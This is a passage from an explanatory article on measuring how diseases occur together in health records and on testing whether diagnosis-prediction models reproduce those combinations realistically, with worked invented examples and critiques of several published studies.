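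These biases affect real results. *A Dynamic Network Approach for the Study of Human Phenotypes* (Hidalgo, Blumm and colleagues, 2009) built disease networks from the American Medicare claims of 13 million hospital patients aged 65 or over, from 1990 to 1993. In these networks, each disease is a point and each strong association is a line between two points. The network based on lift consisted mostly of uncommon diseases, in groups that roughly followed the chapters of ICD-9, while the one based on phi consisted mostly of common diseases, with many links between chapters.

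The researchers tested the networks on 946,580 patients with four hospital visits, comparing the diseases from the first two visits with those from the last two. The two sets of diseases were more closely associated than in a randomised comparison for 95.6% of patients using the phi network and 81.5% using the lift network. The phi network probably did better because most patients mainly have common diseases.

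Hidalgo et al. and Fränti et al. both call lift "relative risk", which can mislead readers. In epidemiology, that term usually means the risk among people with a condition divided by the risk among people without it. In the example, 52% of patients with high blood pressure have high cholesterol, compared with 28% of other patients, so the usual relative risk is 1.9, while the lift is 1.3.

### Adjusting for age and sex

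Diseases that become more common with age tend to occur in the same people even if they are otherwise unrelated. Suppose half of the 10,000 patients are older and half are younger.

| Group | Patients | High blood pressure | High cholesterol | Both | Expected with both | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 1.0 |
| Older | 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 1.0 |
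| All | 10,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 2,600 | 2,000 | 1.3 |

Within each age group, the two conditions are independent. The lift of 1.3 appears only when the groups are combined, because older patients are more likely to have each condition.

In *Temporal disease trajectories condensed from population-wide registry data covering 6.2 million patients*, Jensen, Moseley and colleagues (2014) measured how much adjustment matters in Danish hospital records. For every discharge with a first diagnosis, they randomly chose comparison discharges from the same week, matched on the patient's sex and age group and the type of hospital contact (inpatient, outpatient or emergency). They compared how often a second diagnosis followed within five years in the two groups.

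Of 823,606 ordered pairs of diagnoses, 81,058 had a significant association before any adjustment. Adjusting for age and sex reduced the number to 72,937, and also adjusting for the type of contact reduced it to 62,821. These three factors could therefore account for more than a fifth of the apparent links. Matching patients on them can't remove other differences, such as smoking or income.

Researchers looking for biological links should adjust. But a model that simulates a whole population should reproduce the unadjusted lift of 1.3, because it reflects how often real patients have both conditions.

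### Directed pairs and disease trajectories

A directed pair is two diagnoses that tend to appear in a particular order. Hidalgo and colleagues compared how often each order occurred, after allowing for how common each disease was. Most of the 133,858 pairs of fairly common diseases had little or no preferred direction, and one order was more than ten times as frequent as the other in only 11.7%.

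Four years of records are not enough to establish the order in which a patient's chronic diseases were diagnosed. If a patient's first visit in the data has a diabetes code and the second has a code for high blood pressure, the high blood pressure may still have been diagnosed first, at a visit before the records began.

Jensen and colleagues had almost 15 years of data. For each associated pair, they took the patients with both diagnoses and tested whether significantly more than half had received one of them first. Patients who received both at the same discharge counted as evidence against either order. Only 4,014 pairs passed. The researchers then joined pairs that shared a diagnosis, so A→B and B→C became A→B→C, and counted the patients who followed the whole sequence. This produced 1,171 disease trajectories of four diagnoses, each followed by at least 20 patients. One group of trajectories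 leads from an enlarged prostate through prostate cancer to cancer that has spread and then anaemia.

The team reports that 92% of the trajectories had more than 99% support when they resampled the population. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test measured only whether at least 20 patients would still follow the trajectory in a new sample. Any trajectory with about 32 or more patients would pass, even if the order of its diagnoses had no medical meaning.

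A comparison with Swedish data is more informative. Of 221 leading pairs from Stockholm whose diagnoses both appeared somewhere in the Danish trajectories, 106 (48%) appeared together in at least one trajectory, four times as many as expected by chance. The comparison ignored the order of the diagnoses, so it supports the associations but not their direction. *Trajectories* reports that many later trajectory studies used the same Danish registry, so their agreement with the original results is not independent confirmation.

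The order of diagnoses can also differ from the order in which diseases begin. In the Danish trajectories, COPD is often diagnosed after heart and artery disease. Jensen and colleagues think many of these patients already had COPD at the start, and that doctors recognised it only after another serious illness.

### Evidence for a common cause

Smoking is a known cause of both COPD and artery disease, but diagnosis codes alone could not have established that. Genetic data can help identify shared causes. *Longitudinal analysis of electronic health records* (2025) searched two databases covering 153 million people for conditions that were more common in people later diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease than in others of the same age and sex. More than 70 conditions met this criterion in both databases, and about a quarter of them had some genetic overlap with Alzheimer's. The others may share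 non-genetic causes with it, be early effects of the disease, or reflect more visits to doctors before the diagnosis.

*Genomics and phenomics of body mass index reveals a complex disease network* started instead from a possible cause, body weight. The researchers used genetic evidence to find diseases to which it plausibly contributes, then mapped which of those diseases occurred together. They kept only pairs with a phi of at least 0.2, which would exclude the invented rare pair even though it occurs 50 times as often as expected.

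### Clusters and how to test them

Hundreds of diseases have too many links to examine one by one, so researchers use algorithms to sort the diseases into clusters. Fränti and colleagues did this with primary care and hospital records of 3.8 million Finnish adults from 2015 to 2018. They grouped ICD-10 codes into 205 blocks of related diagnoses and linked two blocks if their lift was at least 1 and at least ten patients had diagnoses from both. This produced 14,254 links.

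The algorithm starts with a rough grouping and moves one block at a time to another cluster whenever this increases the strength of the links inside the clusters. When no single move helps, it merges two clusters at random, splits another, and tries again. After 20,000 rounds, it produced some easily recognisable clusters, such as pregnancy, tumours and injuries. Another cluster combined mental disorders with substance abuse and poisoning.

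The Finnish clusters also depended on the researchers' choices. They chose 15 clusters because that gave clusters of a convenient size, although 17 was the best number by a standard statistical criterion. Their scoring rule favours clusters of equal size, and every cluster contained between 13 and 15 blocks. A French study of emergency patients used a different method and found 16 clusters, five of which contained only one diagnosis. Most of the French clusters differed greatly from the Finnish ones.

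The Finnish algorithm also puts every block in exactly one cluster, even if it belongs in several or in none. It grouped dental disease, for example, with intellectual disability and congenital malformations. Without the dental codes, that cluster would shrink from about 838,000 patients a year to about 88,000. Because the lifts were not adjusted for age, some blocks may be clustered together mainly because they are common among old people. In the cluster labelled "diseases related to aging", 64% of patients were 70 or older.

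To test whether a grouping of patients is stable, researchers have to change the data and see whether similar clusters return. Running an algorithm 20,000 times on the same dataset helps it find a good grouping of those data, but can't show that the grouping is stable. Haue, Holm and colleagues (2025), in *Subgrouping patients with ischemic heart disease*, grouped 72,249 Danish heart patients by their earlier diagnoses and found 31 clusters of more than 500 people. They then repeated the analysis after deleting up to half of the links between similar patients, shuffling links, and removing recent diagnosis codes.

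Deleting links changed the clusters less than shuffling them did. But removing the codes recorded in the three months before the patients' heart scans had about as much effect as shuffling 30% of the links. The clusters therefore depended partly on what doctors recorded while they were investigating the patient's heart.

Checking whether the same patterns appear in other populations is a harder test. ALADYNOULLI, a model that Sarah Urbut and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, summarizes 348 diseases as 21 "signatures". Mass General Brigham's *A New Model Reveals Hidden Disease Signatures and Predicts Health Outcomes* describes these as hidden patterns that influence how a patient's conditions develop. Unlike the Finnish clusters, signatures can share diseases. Colon cancer, for example, is associated with several signatures, according to Dana-Farber Cancer Institute's *Clinical Risk-Assessment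 Model Predicts Future Diseases Based on Existing Patient Data*.

*Bayesian Framework Integrates Health Records and Genetics to Predict Risk* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports results from applying the model to three collections of health and genetic data in Britain and the United States, covering more than 683,000 people. A median of 80% of a signature's composition was preserved across the three collections. Genetic results also supported some signatures. For instance, people with an inherited form of high cholesterol were overrepresented in the cardiovascular signature.

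Agreement across three collections is better evidence of stability than repeated analysis of one dataset. But one of the senior researchers says the team "painstakingly curated" the signatures, so their judgment may account for some of the agreement. The collections also rely on volunteers, and a pattern could appear in all three because similar kinds of people join.

### How false patterns arise

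Studying only hospital patients can create an association between unrelated diseases, or hide a real one. This is Berkson's bias, which the statistician Joseph Berkson described in 1946. Suppose two independent diseases each affect 10% of 100,000 people, so 1,000 people have both. The table shows how the lift among admitted patients depends on who goes to hospital.

| Admission rate with neither disease | With one | With both | Admitted patients with both | Expected number | Lift in hospital |
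|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 20% | 200 | 155 | 1.3 |
| 2% | 20% | 36% | 360 | 836 | 0.4 |

The true lift is 1 in both rows. In the first row, having both diseases makes admission much more likely, so patients with both are overrepresented in hospital. In the second row, either disease is often enough for admission. Most patients with one disease are in hospital because of it, which gives no particular reason to expect the other, while patients without it usually need another reason to be there, such as the other disease.

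The Medicare data that Hidalgo and colleagues used are open to this bias because they cover only people who were admitted to hospital. The Finnish data are less open to it because they include primary care, but only 22% of the recorded contacts had an ICD-10 diagnosis.

Closer monitoring can also produce false links, because people who see doctors more often receive more codes. Fränti and colleagues point out that someone who seeks only dental treatment is less likely to be diagnosed with an alcohol problem than someone who seeks help for their mental health. Some of the association between mental disorders and alcohol problems could therefore arise because mental health patients are more likely to be asked about drinking.

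One remedy is to compare patients who received similar amounts of care. Hidalgo and colleagues found that patients whose diseases had many strong links to other diseases tended to die sooner. This held among patients with the same number of visits or diagnoses, so the pattern was not simply due to sicker patients receiving more codes.

Coding rules can produce associations that have no medical content. Under American ICD-10 rules, a coder who enters hypertensive chronic kidney disease must add a second code for the stage of the kidney disease. The two codes will have a very high lift in any hospital that follows the rule, even though they describe one condition. Similarly, many of the pairs with the highest lifts in Finland were closely related diagnoses. The highest lift, 170, was between viral infections of the central nervous system and inflammatory diseases of the central nervous system.

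Coding rules can also make two codes less likely to appear together. *Revealing Interconnections Between Diseases* (Ermilova, Kornilov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a code for type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar, which makes a separate code for high blood sugar unnecessary. The two codes may then seldom appear together, even though the conditions do.

### Do different methods find the same links?

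Ermilova and colleagues compared ten ways of finding links between 1,754 disease categories. Three methods used the records of 223,291 patients in MIMIC-IV: two statistical measures of co-occurrence and a small transformer that learned to fill in missing codes. Two used models already trained on medical records or clinical notes, and two compared the wording of disease names. For the other three, the researchers gave large language models (DeepSeek-V3, YandexGPT-5 and Qwen-3) one category at a time and asked which others were likely to appear in the same patient's record.

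The language models agreed very little with the other methods. The rank correlations were between −0.03 and 0.12, where 1 would mean that two methods put all the pairs in the same order. The researchers also treated the results of one statistical test as the right answers and measured how well other methods recovered them. The three language models had AUPRCs of 0.050 to 0.055. If the right answers were the top 5% of pairs, as elsewhere in the comparison, guessing would score about 0.05.

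Part of the disagreement may arise because the language models listed related categories instead of scoring every pair. If a list named 1% of the categories and the rest counted as equally unrelated, its rank correlation with a detailed score could not exceed about 0.17, even if it named exactly the right diseases.

The methods also seem to detect different kinds of relationship. The statistical test linked both lung cancer and prostate cancer to type 2 diabetes, lipid disorders, high blood pressure and chronic coronary disease. Ermilova and colleagues regard these links as genuine clinical patterns, but the test did not adjust for age, and all four conditions are common in older patients. For lung cancer, a medical-record model, a text-comparison model and a language model found links that the test did not, mostly with other tumours, including cancers of the windpipe and larynx. These tumours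 are close to lung cancer in anatomy and in the ICD, but that does not mean they occur in the same patients.

The researchers suggest trusting links more when many methods find them, which is reasonable if the methods make different mistakes. But several of these models learned from similar text, and two that compare disease names could agree because the names contain the same words. The study had no independent list of true disease links to test this.

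### Using an observed pattern as a reference

The lifts in a set of real records can be used to check whether a model's predicted codes occur together realistically. The records and the predictions need to cover the same kind of patients and use the same coding system and grouping of codes. Even within the Medicare data, Hidalgo and colleagues found that diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease were more strongly associated in black men than in white men, while the reverse was true of heart attacks and high cholesterol. These differences could come from biology, environment or the quality of care. A model that matches the average for all men could still be wrong about both groups.

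The reference includes any associations that the hospital's admissions, monitoring and coding rules produced, so it can't serve as a list of biological facts. A model that accurately imitates the records should reproduce those associations too.

A patient's chance of having a second disease, given the first, is the lift multiplied by the second disease's overall frequency, so lift alone is not a forecast for an individual. For high cholesterol in someone with high blood pressure, the chance is 1.3 × 40%, or 52%. For the rare pair, it is 50 × 0.3%, or 15%. A doctor who used that link to predict the second disease in all 20 patients with the first would be wrong about 17 of them.

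## Whether predicted codes occur together as they do in real patients

A model can give every diagnosis the right probability without indicating which diagnoses will appear together. Suppose a patient's next visit will contain either codes A and B or codes C and D, with equal probability. Every code then has a probability of 0.5, and a model that outputs those four numbers is exactly right about each one. But if someone builds a visit by flipping a coin for each code, 14 of the 16 equally likely results are combinations that never occur, such as A with C or all four codes at once.

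A ranked list has the same problem. If the top two codes are A and C, which never occur together, they always include exactly one of the two recorded codes, so recall@2 is 0.5. If the top two are A and B, which do occur together, they include both recorded codes half the time and neither the other half, so recall@2 is also 0.5 on average.

The invented 67-year-old woman has a 35% chance of heart failure and a 12% chance of a heart rhythm disorder, so her chance of having both could be anything from 0% to 12%. It would be 4.2% if the two were independent, and 12% if she could develop the rhythm disorder only along with heart failure.

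### Which designs can represent combinations

RAVEN and similar models output a separate probability for each code, so they can't represent a link between two codes within one patient's next visit. Scores that sum to 1 over the whole vocabulary have the same limitation. So does the method in *Coverage-Aware Reasoning with Medical Tokens for Diagnosis Prediction*, where a language model makes 16 attempts, each at naming one diagnosis. In the example above, the ideal set of attempts would name all four codes and get perfect recall, even though the four can't occur together in one visit.

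Predicting a separate probability for each code can reproduce some comorbidity across a population. In the earlier example, high blood pressure and high cholesterol had a lift of 1.3 only because both were more common in older patients. If a model gave every patient the right two probabilities for their age, drawing the codes independently would reproduce that lift. Independent draws fail only when diseases are linked among patients with the same history. A realistic lift across a population therefore does not prove that a model represents which codes tend to occur together in an individual patient.

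Generative models can represent such links because each event they draw affects the next. Once the model has drawn A, a well-trained one gives B a probability near 1 and C and D probabilities near 0:

chance of A and B = chance of A × chance of B given A

The codes of a visit have no natural order, so Waxler and colleagues put diagnoses with the same date in random order, and Comet has to learn to complete a set from any starting point. TWICE lists events of the same kind with the same timestamp alphabetically. When Lyu and colleagues shuffled these events in a smaller version of the model, its average AUROC hardly changed, but its simulated patients went on ventilators far too often, with an average predicted probability of new ventilation of 0.19 compared with a real rate of 0.06. A model's simulated futures can therefore become much less realistic while it ranks patients almost as well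 as before.

Comet can learn strict rules about which pieces of a diagnosis code can be combined. It builds each ICD-10 code from up to three pieces, and only 0.011% of the diagnoses from its largest version were codes that don't exist. Comorbidity is harder to check because almost any two diseases can occur in the same person, so a check has to measure how often they occur together.

Lyu and colleagues point out that simulation also keeps risks consistent with each other when they are all counted from the same set of futures. A patient who dies in a simulated future can't also leave intensive care alive in it, whereas separately trained models for death and discharge have no such constraint. But consistent risks can still be wrong, and estimating the risks of rare combinations, as with rare diseases, requires many simulated futures.

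### How to test combinations

A basic test has five steps:

1. Give the model each test patient's record up to a chosen date and generate one future of fixed length, such as a year.
2. Count how many simulated futures contain each code and each pair of codes.
3. Count the same codes and pairs in the patients' real records for the same period.
4. Compare the two sets of counts.
5. Estimate how much they would differ by chance if the model were perfect.

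Sampling settings can affect how often predicted codes occur together. *CEHR-GPT* (2024), which describes a generator of artificial patient records, shows disease pairs from a version that used a "top-p" setting of 95%. This setting normally removes the least likely options at every step, so rare codes and the pairs that contain them may appear too seldom. Comet and TWICE instead sample from the full set of probabilities.

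The fifth step is necessary because real and simulated counts both vary by chance. If a pair truly occurs in 1% of patients, each set of 10,000 futures will contain it about 100 times, and the two counts will typically differ by about 14. If only five patients are expected to have the pair, the counts will typically differ by about three, so even a perfect model will often look badly wrong on rare pairs.

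Lyu and colleagues measure this noise with a swap test. For each patient, they swap the real and simulated futures with 50% probability. If the model were perfect, both futures would come from the same distribution, so swapping them would make no systematic difference. They repeat the random swaps across all patients 999 times, calculate the error each time and take the median as the noise level. A model whose error is 1.0 times the noise level has no detectable fault, and one at 2.0 has twice the error expected by chance.

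#### Why raw pair counts are not enough

The invented example below compares 10,000 real patients with a simulation that matches the frequency of each code but draws the codes independently.

| Pair | Real patients with both | Simulated patients with both | Real lift | Simulated lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure (5,000) and high cholesterol (4,000) | 2,600 | 2,000 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Diabetes (2,000) and kidney disease (1,000) | 500 | 200 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
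| Heart rhythm disorder (500) and heart failure (300) | 75 | 15 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

The correlation between the real and simulated counts is 0.997, even though the simulation contains no comorbidity. Pairs of common codes have higher counts than pairs of rare codes in both columns, which is enough to produce a near-perfect correlation. Comparing lifts shows that the simulation fails to reproduce comorbidity. Lifts are unreliable for rare pairs, so it makes sense to compare them only for pairs with enough expected cases and to report the raw counts as well.

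Researchers should also repeat the test for new diagnoses only, because a model that copies codes from a patient's history reproduces old pairs without having learned any link between the diseases. They can do this by deleting every code already in the patient's history from both the real and the simulated future. They should separately count pairs of one old and one new code, since many new diseases develop in people who already have a related one, such as heart failure after a heart attack.

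Finally, results should be separated by how common the codes are, as with single diagnoses. Pairs carry an added risk, because many of them hardly ever occur and can dilute errors on the common ones.

#### Lessons from artificial patient records

Researchers who generate artificial patient records have used parts of this test for years. *Boosting Deep Learning Risk Prediction with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) compared heat maps of the 20 most frequent diagnoses, which form only 190 pairs. *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation* (2026) uses the 50 most common ICD-9 codes, or 1,225 pairs. It warns that a generator can match the frequency of each code and still get the combinations wrong, and recommends checking at least single codes, pairs of codes and the structure of the records. But it compares co-occurrence tables, so common codes can produce much of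 the agreement, as in the invented example.

Correlations adjust for how common each code is, but tests that compare them can be too lenient for rare diseases. *Generating Synthetic Electronic Health Record Data* (2024) compared nine generators on 100,000 random pairs from 1,773 groups of diagnoses, and marked pairs whose correlations in real and synthetic data differed by less than 0.01. If two diseases each affect 0.5% of patients and occur together twice as often as expected by chance, their correlation (phi) is only 0.005. A generator that missed this link would still be within 0.01 of the real correlation.

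*CEHR-GPT* compared networks of conditions centred on type 2 diabetes using raw frequency and a variant of lift. The variant cubes the frequency of the pair, so it favours common pairs more than lift does.

The clearest failure is in pairs of codes from different visits. *Synthesize High-dimensional Longitudinal Electronic Health Records via Hierarchical Autoregressive Language Model* (2023) tested single codes, pairs within a visit and pairs across successive visits. Three older models reproduced the frequencies of single codes well, but their results for pairs across successive visits had essentially no correlation with the real data. A test that pools all of a patient's codes could miss this failure because it ignores the order of diagnoses, which is part of a disease trajectory.

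### Comet's pairs over one year

Waxler and colleagues' test of Comet on 20,000 patients is the largest of three recent tests that compare simulated futures with the same patients' real ones. Each simulation started at the end of the patient's last visit before 2022. The team counted pairs of three-character ICD-10 codes and summarised the differences between the real and simulated frequencies as follows:

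error = √(average of [log₁₀(real frequency + ε) − log₁₀(simulated frequency + ε)]²)

ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm defined when a pair never occurs. (The printed formula leaves out the averaging, but the measure's name, root-mean-squared log error, implies it.) For pairs of diagnoses, the error was 0.117 in the smallest version of Comet and 0.102 in the largest. An error of 0.102 means that the real and simulated frequencies typically differed by a factor of about 1.26.

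That is close agreement, but it is unclear how much of it reflects comorbidity. The largest version's error for single diagnoses was 0.281, almost three times its error for pairs, although pairs should be harder to get right. The error for pairs is probably lower because most possible pairs are so rare in both the real and simulated records that ε makes their differences almost disappear. Waxler and colleagues also don't report what the error for pairs would be from chance alone, or if codes were drawn independently, to compare with 0.102.

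The selection of simulated futures and patients could also affect the results. The team discarded simulated futures that did not reach one year within 2,000 tokens. These probably belonged mostly to patients with a lot of medical care, who contribute the most pairs of codes. A patient with 10 codes has 45 pairs, and one with 20 codes has 190. The team also included only patients with a real visit more than a year after the starting point, which excluded everyone who died during that year.

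Two codes counted as a pair even if they came from visits many months apart. The result therefore supports the claim that Comet's simulated years contain realistic combinations of diagnoses, but it doesn't show whether individual visits do. The pairs also included old diagnoses, so some of the agreement may come from chronic diseases that Comet correctly repeated.

### The Tokyo simulator's baseline

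Akagi and colleagues tested simulations for 7,907 patients admitted to a Tokyo hospital in 2023, starting at noon on each day of a hospital stay, up to day 30. They compared these with a baseline that ignored each patient's history and used randomly chosen futures of other patients from the 2022 records. These futures had actually happened, so they contained real combinations of diseases.

The simulator beat this baseline on the frequencies of 1,334 common diagnosis codes, so it did more than reproduce the previous year's averages. The correlation between real and simulated frequencies was above 0.98. Part of its advantage may have come from having information about the type of patients in the test, who were all new to the hospital's records. The 2022 records could include people who had been going there for years.

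The study also reports a correlation above 0.999 for co-occurrence, but for 7,503 pairs of laboratory tests (formed from 123 tests), not for diagnoses. Doctors often order tests in standard groups, so a model can learn many of these pairs from ordering habits. The correlation also uses raw frequencies, which gave 0.997 in the invented example with no comorbidity. The result shows that the simulator reproduces how the hospital orders tests, but not whether the simulated diagnoses occur together realistically.

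### TWICE's swap test

Of the three tests, only Lyu and colleagues' test of TWICE included an estimate of the noise level. They generated the second 24 hours of 8,947 intensive care stays and compared single events and pairs of events with what really happened. The swap test used one stay from each of 5,747 patients.

Across 15 types of pair, TWICE's error was between 1.02 and 1.13 times the noise level. For nine types, the difference from chance was statistically significant but small. For pairs of diagnoses, the ratio was 1.03, and the difference was not significant. The table includes two other comparisons, both using all 8,947 stays. For one, the researchers calculated how often each pair would occur if the codes were independent, using the real frequency of each code. For the other, they compared two random halves of the real data.

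| Type of pair | TWICE's error | Error if codes were independent | Error between halves of the real data | TWICE's error ÷ noise level (swap test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two diagnoses | 0.150 | 0.174 | 0.196 | 1.03 |
| Diagnosis and medication | 0.148 | 0.137 | 0.191 | 1.05 |
| Two medications | 0.200 | 0.182 | 0.265 | 1.02 |
| Two laboratory tests | 0.180 | 0.338 | 0.232 | 1.04 |
| Two bedside measurements | 0.161 | 0.454 | 0.250 | 1.04 |

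For laboratory tests and bedside measurements, TWICE is far better than the independent calculation, so it has learned which of these events go together. For diagnoses, it is only slightly better overall, and the independent calculation has the lower error for six of the 15 types of pair. The independent calculation has an advantage because it uses the real frequency of each code and has no random variation from simulated futures.

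Even so, the diagnosis row suggests that the test is too noisy to reveal much about comorbidity. The error between two halves of the real patients is 0.196, which is larger than the error of 0.174 between the full data and the independent calculation, which contains no comorbidity. The error between the halves is larger partly because each half contains fewer patients. But if leaving out comorbidity entirely produces such a small error, a ratio of 1.03 is weak evidence that TWICE gets comorbidity right.

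#### Diagnoses appear only at discharge

TWICE's records place diagnoses at the time of discharge, so a diagnosis can appear in the 24-hour window only if the stay ends within it. This makes any two diagnoses look linked.

Suppose codes are recorded at discharge and 10% of patients leave hospital within the window. Among those patients, 20% have one disease and 30% have another, independently. Across all patients, 2% then have the first code in the window, 3% have the second and 0.6% have both. If the codes were independent across all patients, only 0.06% would have both. The lift is therefore 10, entirely because of the time of discharge. TWICE could beat the independent calculation on pairs of diagnoses just by writing each patient's diagnoses together at the end of the stay.

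The timing of discharge might also explain why single diagnoses had the highest error, at 1.32 times the noise level, although no individual diagnosis differed significantly. If slightly too many or too few simulated patients left hospital within the day, the frequencies of all diagnoses would shift slightly in the same direction.

A better test would run each simulated stay until discharge and then compare its full list of diagnoses with the real one. Lyu and colleagues already have such simulated stays, which they used to predict discharge diagnoses one at a time. About 28% of them reached the length limit before discharge, so a test of diagnosis pairs would have to allow for the missing long stays.

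#### Patterns that pair counts miss

A model can match pair counts fairly well and still get an important sequence wrong, as another of the team's tests shows. When a patient's potassium was dangerously high, clinicians ordered insulin, which lowers potassium, within two hours in 26% of cases, compared with only 12% in TWICE's simulated futures. The pair test couldn't have found this error because it records that potassium was tested but not the result.

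The same could happen with diagnoses. A model might produce the right number of patients with both diabetes and kidney disease, but too few who develop kidney disease after years of poorly controlled diabetes. To detect this, researchers would have to select patients with that history and compare how often kidney disease follows in the real and simulated records.

### Matching a population without using anyone's history

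All these counts pool many patients, so a model can match them without using any individual's history. For example, real futures shuffled among patients, as described earlier, would match them all. The Tokyo baseline would also match them, apart from random variation, if the hospital's patients had been the same in 2022 and 2023.

Lyu and colleagues tested whether the futures TWICE simulates fit the particular patient. They measured the overlap between a patient's real and simulated futures as the number of distinct events found in both, divided by the number found in either. If the real future contains A, B and C and the simulated one contains B, C and D, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5.

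| Futures compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| A patient's real future and a simulated future for the same patient | 0.526 |
| A patient's real future and a simulated future for another patient | 0.278 |
| Two simulated futures for the same patient | 0.522 |

A simulated future overlaps almost twice as much with its own patient's real future as with another patient's. TWICE therefore uses the patient's history, and a model that only matched population averages would fail this test. The last row gives an idea of how high the overlap could be. If TWICE were perfect, a patient's real future would be like one more simulated future, so the first and last rows would have the same overlap on average. They differed by 0.004, which was not statistically significant.

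But a model can have similar overlaps and still predict the wrong combinations. In the example at the start of this section, a perfect model would score 0.5 on both comparisons. A model that drew the four codes independently would have an average overlap of about 0.35 with the real visit and about 0.33 between two of its own simulated visits. These are also close, even though seven in eight of the model's visits are impossible.

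The overlap is also weak evidence about diagnoses, because it counts every kind of event in the next 24 hours. Someone on a ventilator will probably have ventilator readings again the next day, while many other patients will have none, and repeated measurements like these could produce most of the gap between 0.526 and 0.278. The team tested how well TWICE predicted the next item at 571,002 sampled positions in the patients' records, and only 579 of those items were diagnoses. TWICE's top prediction was right for 92.6% of bedside and ventilator codes but only 29.4% of diagnoses.

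TWICE's AUROC of 0.693 for new diagnoses is better evidence that its predictions depend on the patient, but that test scores each disease separately. To test whether TWICE predicts the right combinations of new diagnoses for the right patients, researchers would need to repeat the overlap test using only new diagnoses, in futures that run until discharge. They would also need to compare the result with the overlap from drawing each patient's diagnoses independently, using the same predicted probabilities.

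## Whether the model knows more than which diagnoses are common together

Supporters of diagnosis prediction models as medical tools usually argue that a model must have learned something clinically meaningful, because it predicts codes that researchers have hidden from it and its predictions follow known comorbidities, such as heart failure after a heart attack.

Models predict hidden codes, but they can achieve much of this success by copying old diagnoses and listing common ones. Their predictions also match known comorbidities, but predictions from a simple table of lifts would too. The table below shows each disease's overall frequency multiplied by its lift with heart attack, for the four conditions not yet on the 67-year-old woman's record after her second visit. The figures are invented.

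| Condition | Frequency in all patients | Lift with heart attack | Risk after a heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipid disorders | 30% | 1.4 | 42% |
| Heart failure | 5% | 5.0 | 25% |
| Heart rhythm disorder | 6% | 2.0 | 12% |
| Pneumonia | 5% | 1.4 | 7% |

Lipid disorders and heart failure come first, as in the transformer's predictions, even though this method uses only one fact about the woman. A model whose predictions match known comorbidities may therefore have learned only which diagnoses are common together.

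### What makes a prediction clinically meaningful

A prediction that a patient will develop a disease is clinically meaningful if it meets four conditions:

1. The disease is new to the patient.
2. The prediction comes early enough for someone to act on it.
3. It is more accurate than a prediction from the patient's age, sex and known diseases.
4. It could change the patient's care.

This definition leaves out repeated diagnoses, which can still be useful to predict for planning and record-keeping. How early a prediction must come to be useful depends on the disease. An hour's warning is enough for dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care, but not for a dementia diagnosis.

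The transformer gave the woman a 35% chance of heart failure, which was not yet in her record. Suppose her doctor orders a heart scan for anyone whose risk is above 20%. If 30% of women her age with the same known diseases get a heart failure code at their next visit, she would get the scan even without the model. If only 10% do, she would get it only because of the model's prediction. The extra scan would be valuable only if the 35% were accurate, which researchers can check only by following many patients with similar predictions.

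### Simpler explanations and how to test them

Each of the simpler explanations for a good score has a test that could expose it.

| Possible explanation | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| The model uses only which diseases usually accompany the known ones | A table of pairwise associations |
| It detects older people who see doctors often | A model with only age, sex and number of visits |
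| It detects people who are ill in general | A comorbidity score, combined with age and sex |
| It uses which diagnoses are on record but not their order | The same histories with their order shuffled |

If a model does no better than the simple alternative, its score is no evidence that it has learned more than which diagnoses are common together. A better score rules out that explanation but leaves others possible.

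#### Age, sex and number of visits

Age and sex are enough to predict some diseases well. In *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026), predictions from age, sex and body mass index alone had an AUROC of 0.80 for dementia and 0.76 for heart failure, but only 0.54 for Crohn's disease, an inflammatory bowel disease. RAVEN's AUROC for dementia within two years was 0.789. The two studies used different patients, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a score near 0.8 for dementia is possible without information about comorbidity.

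Gao and colleagues therefore compared RAVEN with two standard models that used age, sex, race and ethnicity, and measures of healthcare use such as the number of visits and codes. They also repeated the tests on people at realistic risk, such as men for prostate cancer and people aged 45 or over for heart failure.

RAVEN's AUROC for predicting heart failure within two years fell from 0.857 among all patients to 0.810 among those aged 45 or over, probably because part of the higher score came from separating young people from old. The better of the two simple models scored 0.739 in the older group. RAVEN had the highest AUROC in all 12 of these restricted tests. When the researchers divided patients into finer groups by age and sex, RAVEN scored higher than the best simple model in 73 of 88 groups, including all 16 for heart failure, where its median advantage was 0.113.

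This is good evidence that RAVEN does more than detect older people who see doctors often. But the simple models had no information about which diseases each patient had. Adding past heart attacks and high blood pressure to those models might remove much of RAVEN's advantage. RAVEN also uses data on drugs and test results, so its advantage may not come from patterns among diagnoses.

#### Comorbidity scores

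Ledebur and colleagues trained a transformer on the hospital diagnoses of 7.4 million people in Austria from 1997 to 2009. They then gave its numerical summary of each patient's history, along with age and sex, to a small neural network. A second network of the same design received age, sex and, in place of the summary, the Elixhauser score, a measure of known disease. Both networks predicted which of 131 groups of diseases would first appear in patients' hospital records between 2010 and 2014.

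The version with the transformer had the higher AUROC for 93 of the 131 groups, but the median gain was only 0.006. This means that it correctly ranks about six more of every 1,000 pairs made up of one patient who gets the disease and one who does not. The gains were largest for mental disorders, with a median of 0.030, and small or absent for cancers, infections and skin diseases.

For the combined outcome of death in hospital or diagnoses from two new disease groups, the AUROC was 0.726 with the transformer and 0.722 with the Elixhauser score. The gap was about as small when both models also included the time since the last admission.

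The difference looks larger in the comparison described earlier, between patients with similar Elixhauser-based risk whose risk the transformer raised most and those whose risk it lowered most. Over five years, the patients whose risk it raised most averaged 132 to 183 fewer days free of the combined outcome, depending on age. They had the outcome at a similar rate to patients about 13 years older whose risk it lowered most. The gain in AUROC can still be tiny because AUROC also counts the many patients for whom the models predicted nearly the same risk.

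A much simpler model might find the same people, though, because those whose risk the transformer raised most had averaged 8.20 different diagnoses, compared with 4.58 in the other group. The Elixhauser score combines 31 types of condition into one number, so a harder test would compare the transformer with a simple model that uses each condition separately, along with the number of diagnoses and visits. The study also included only people who had some hospital contact between 2010 and 2014, which nobody could have known in advance.

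#### Pairwise associations and code counts

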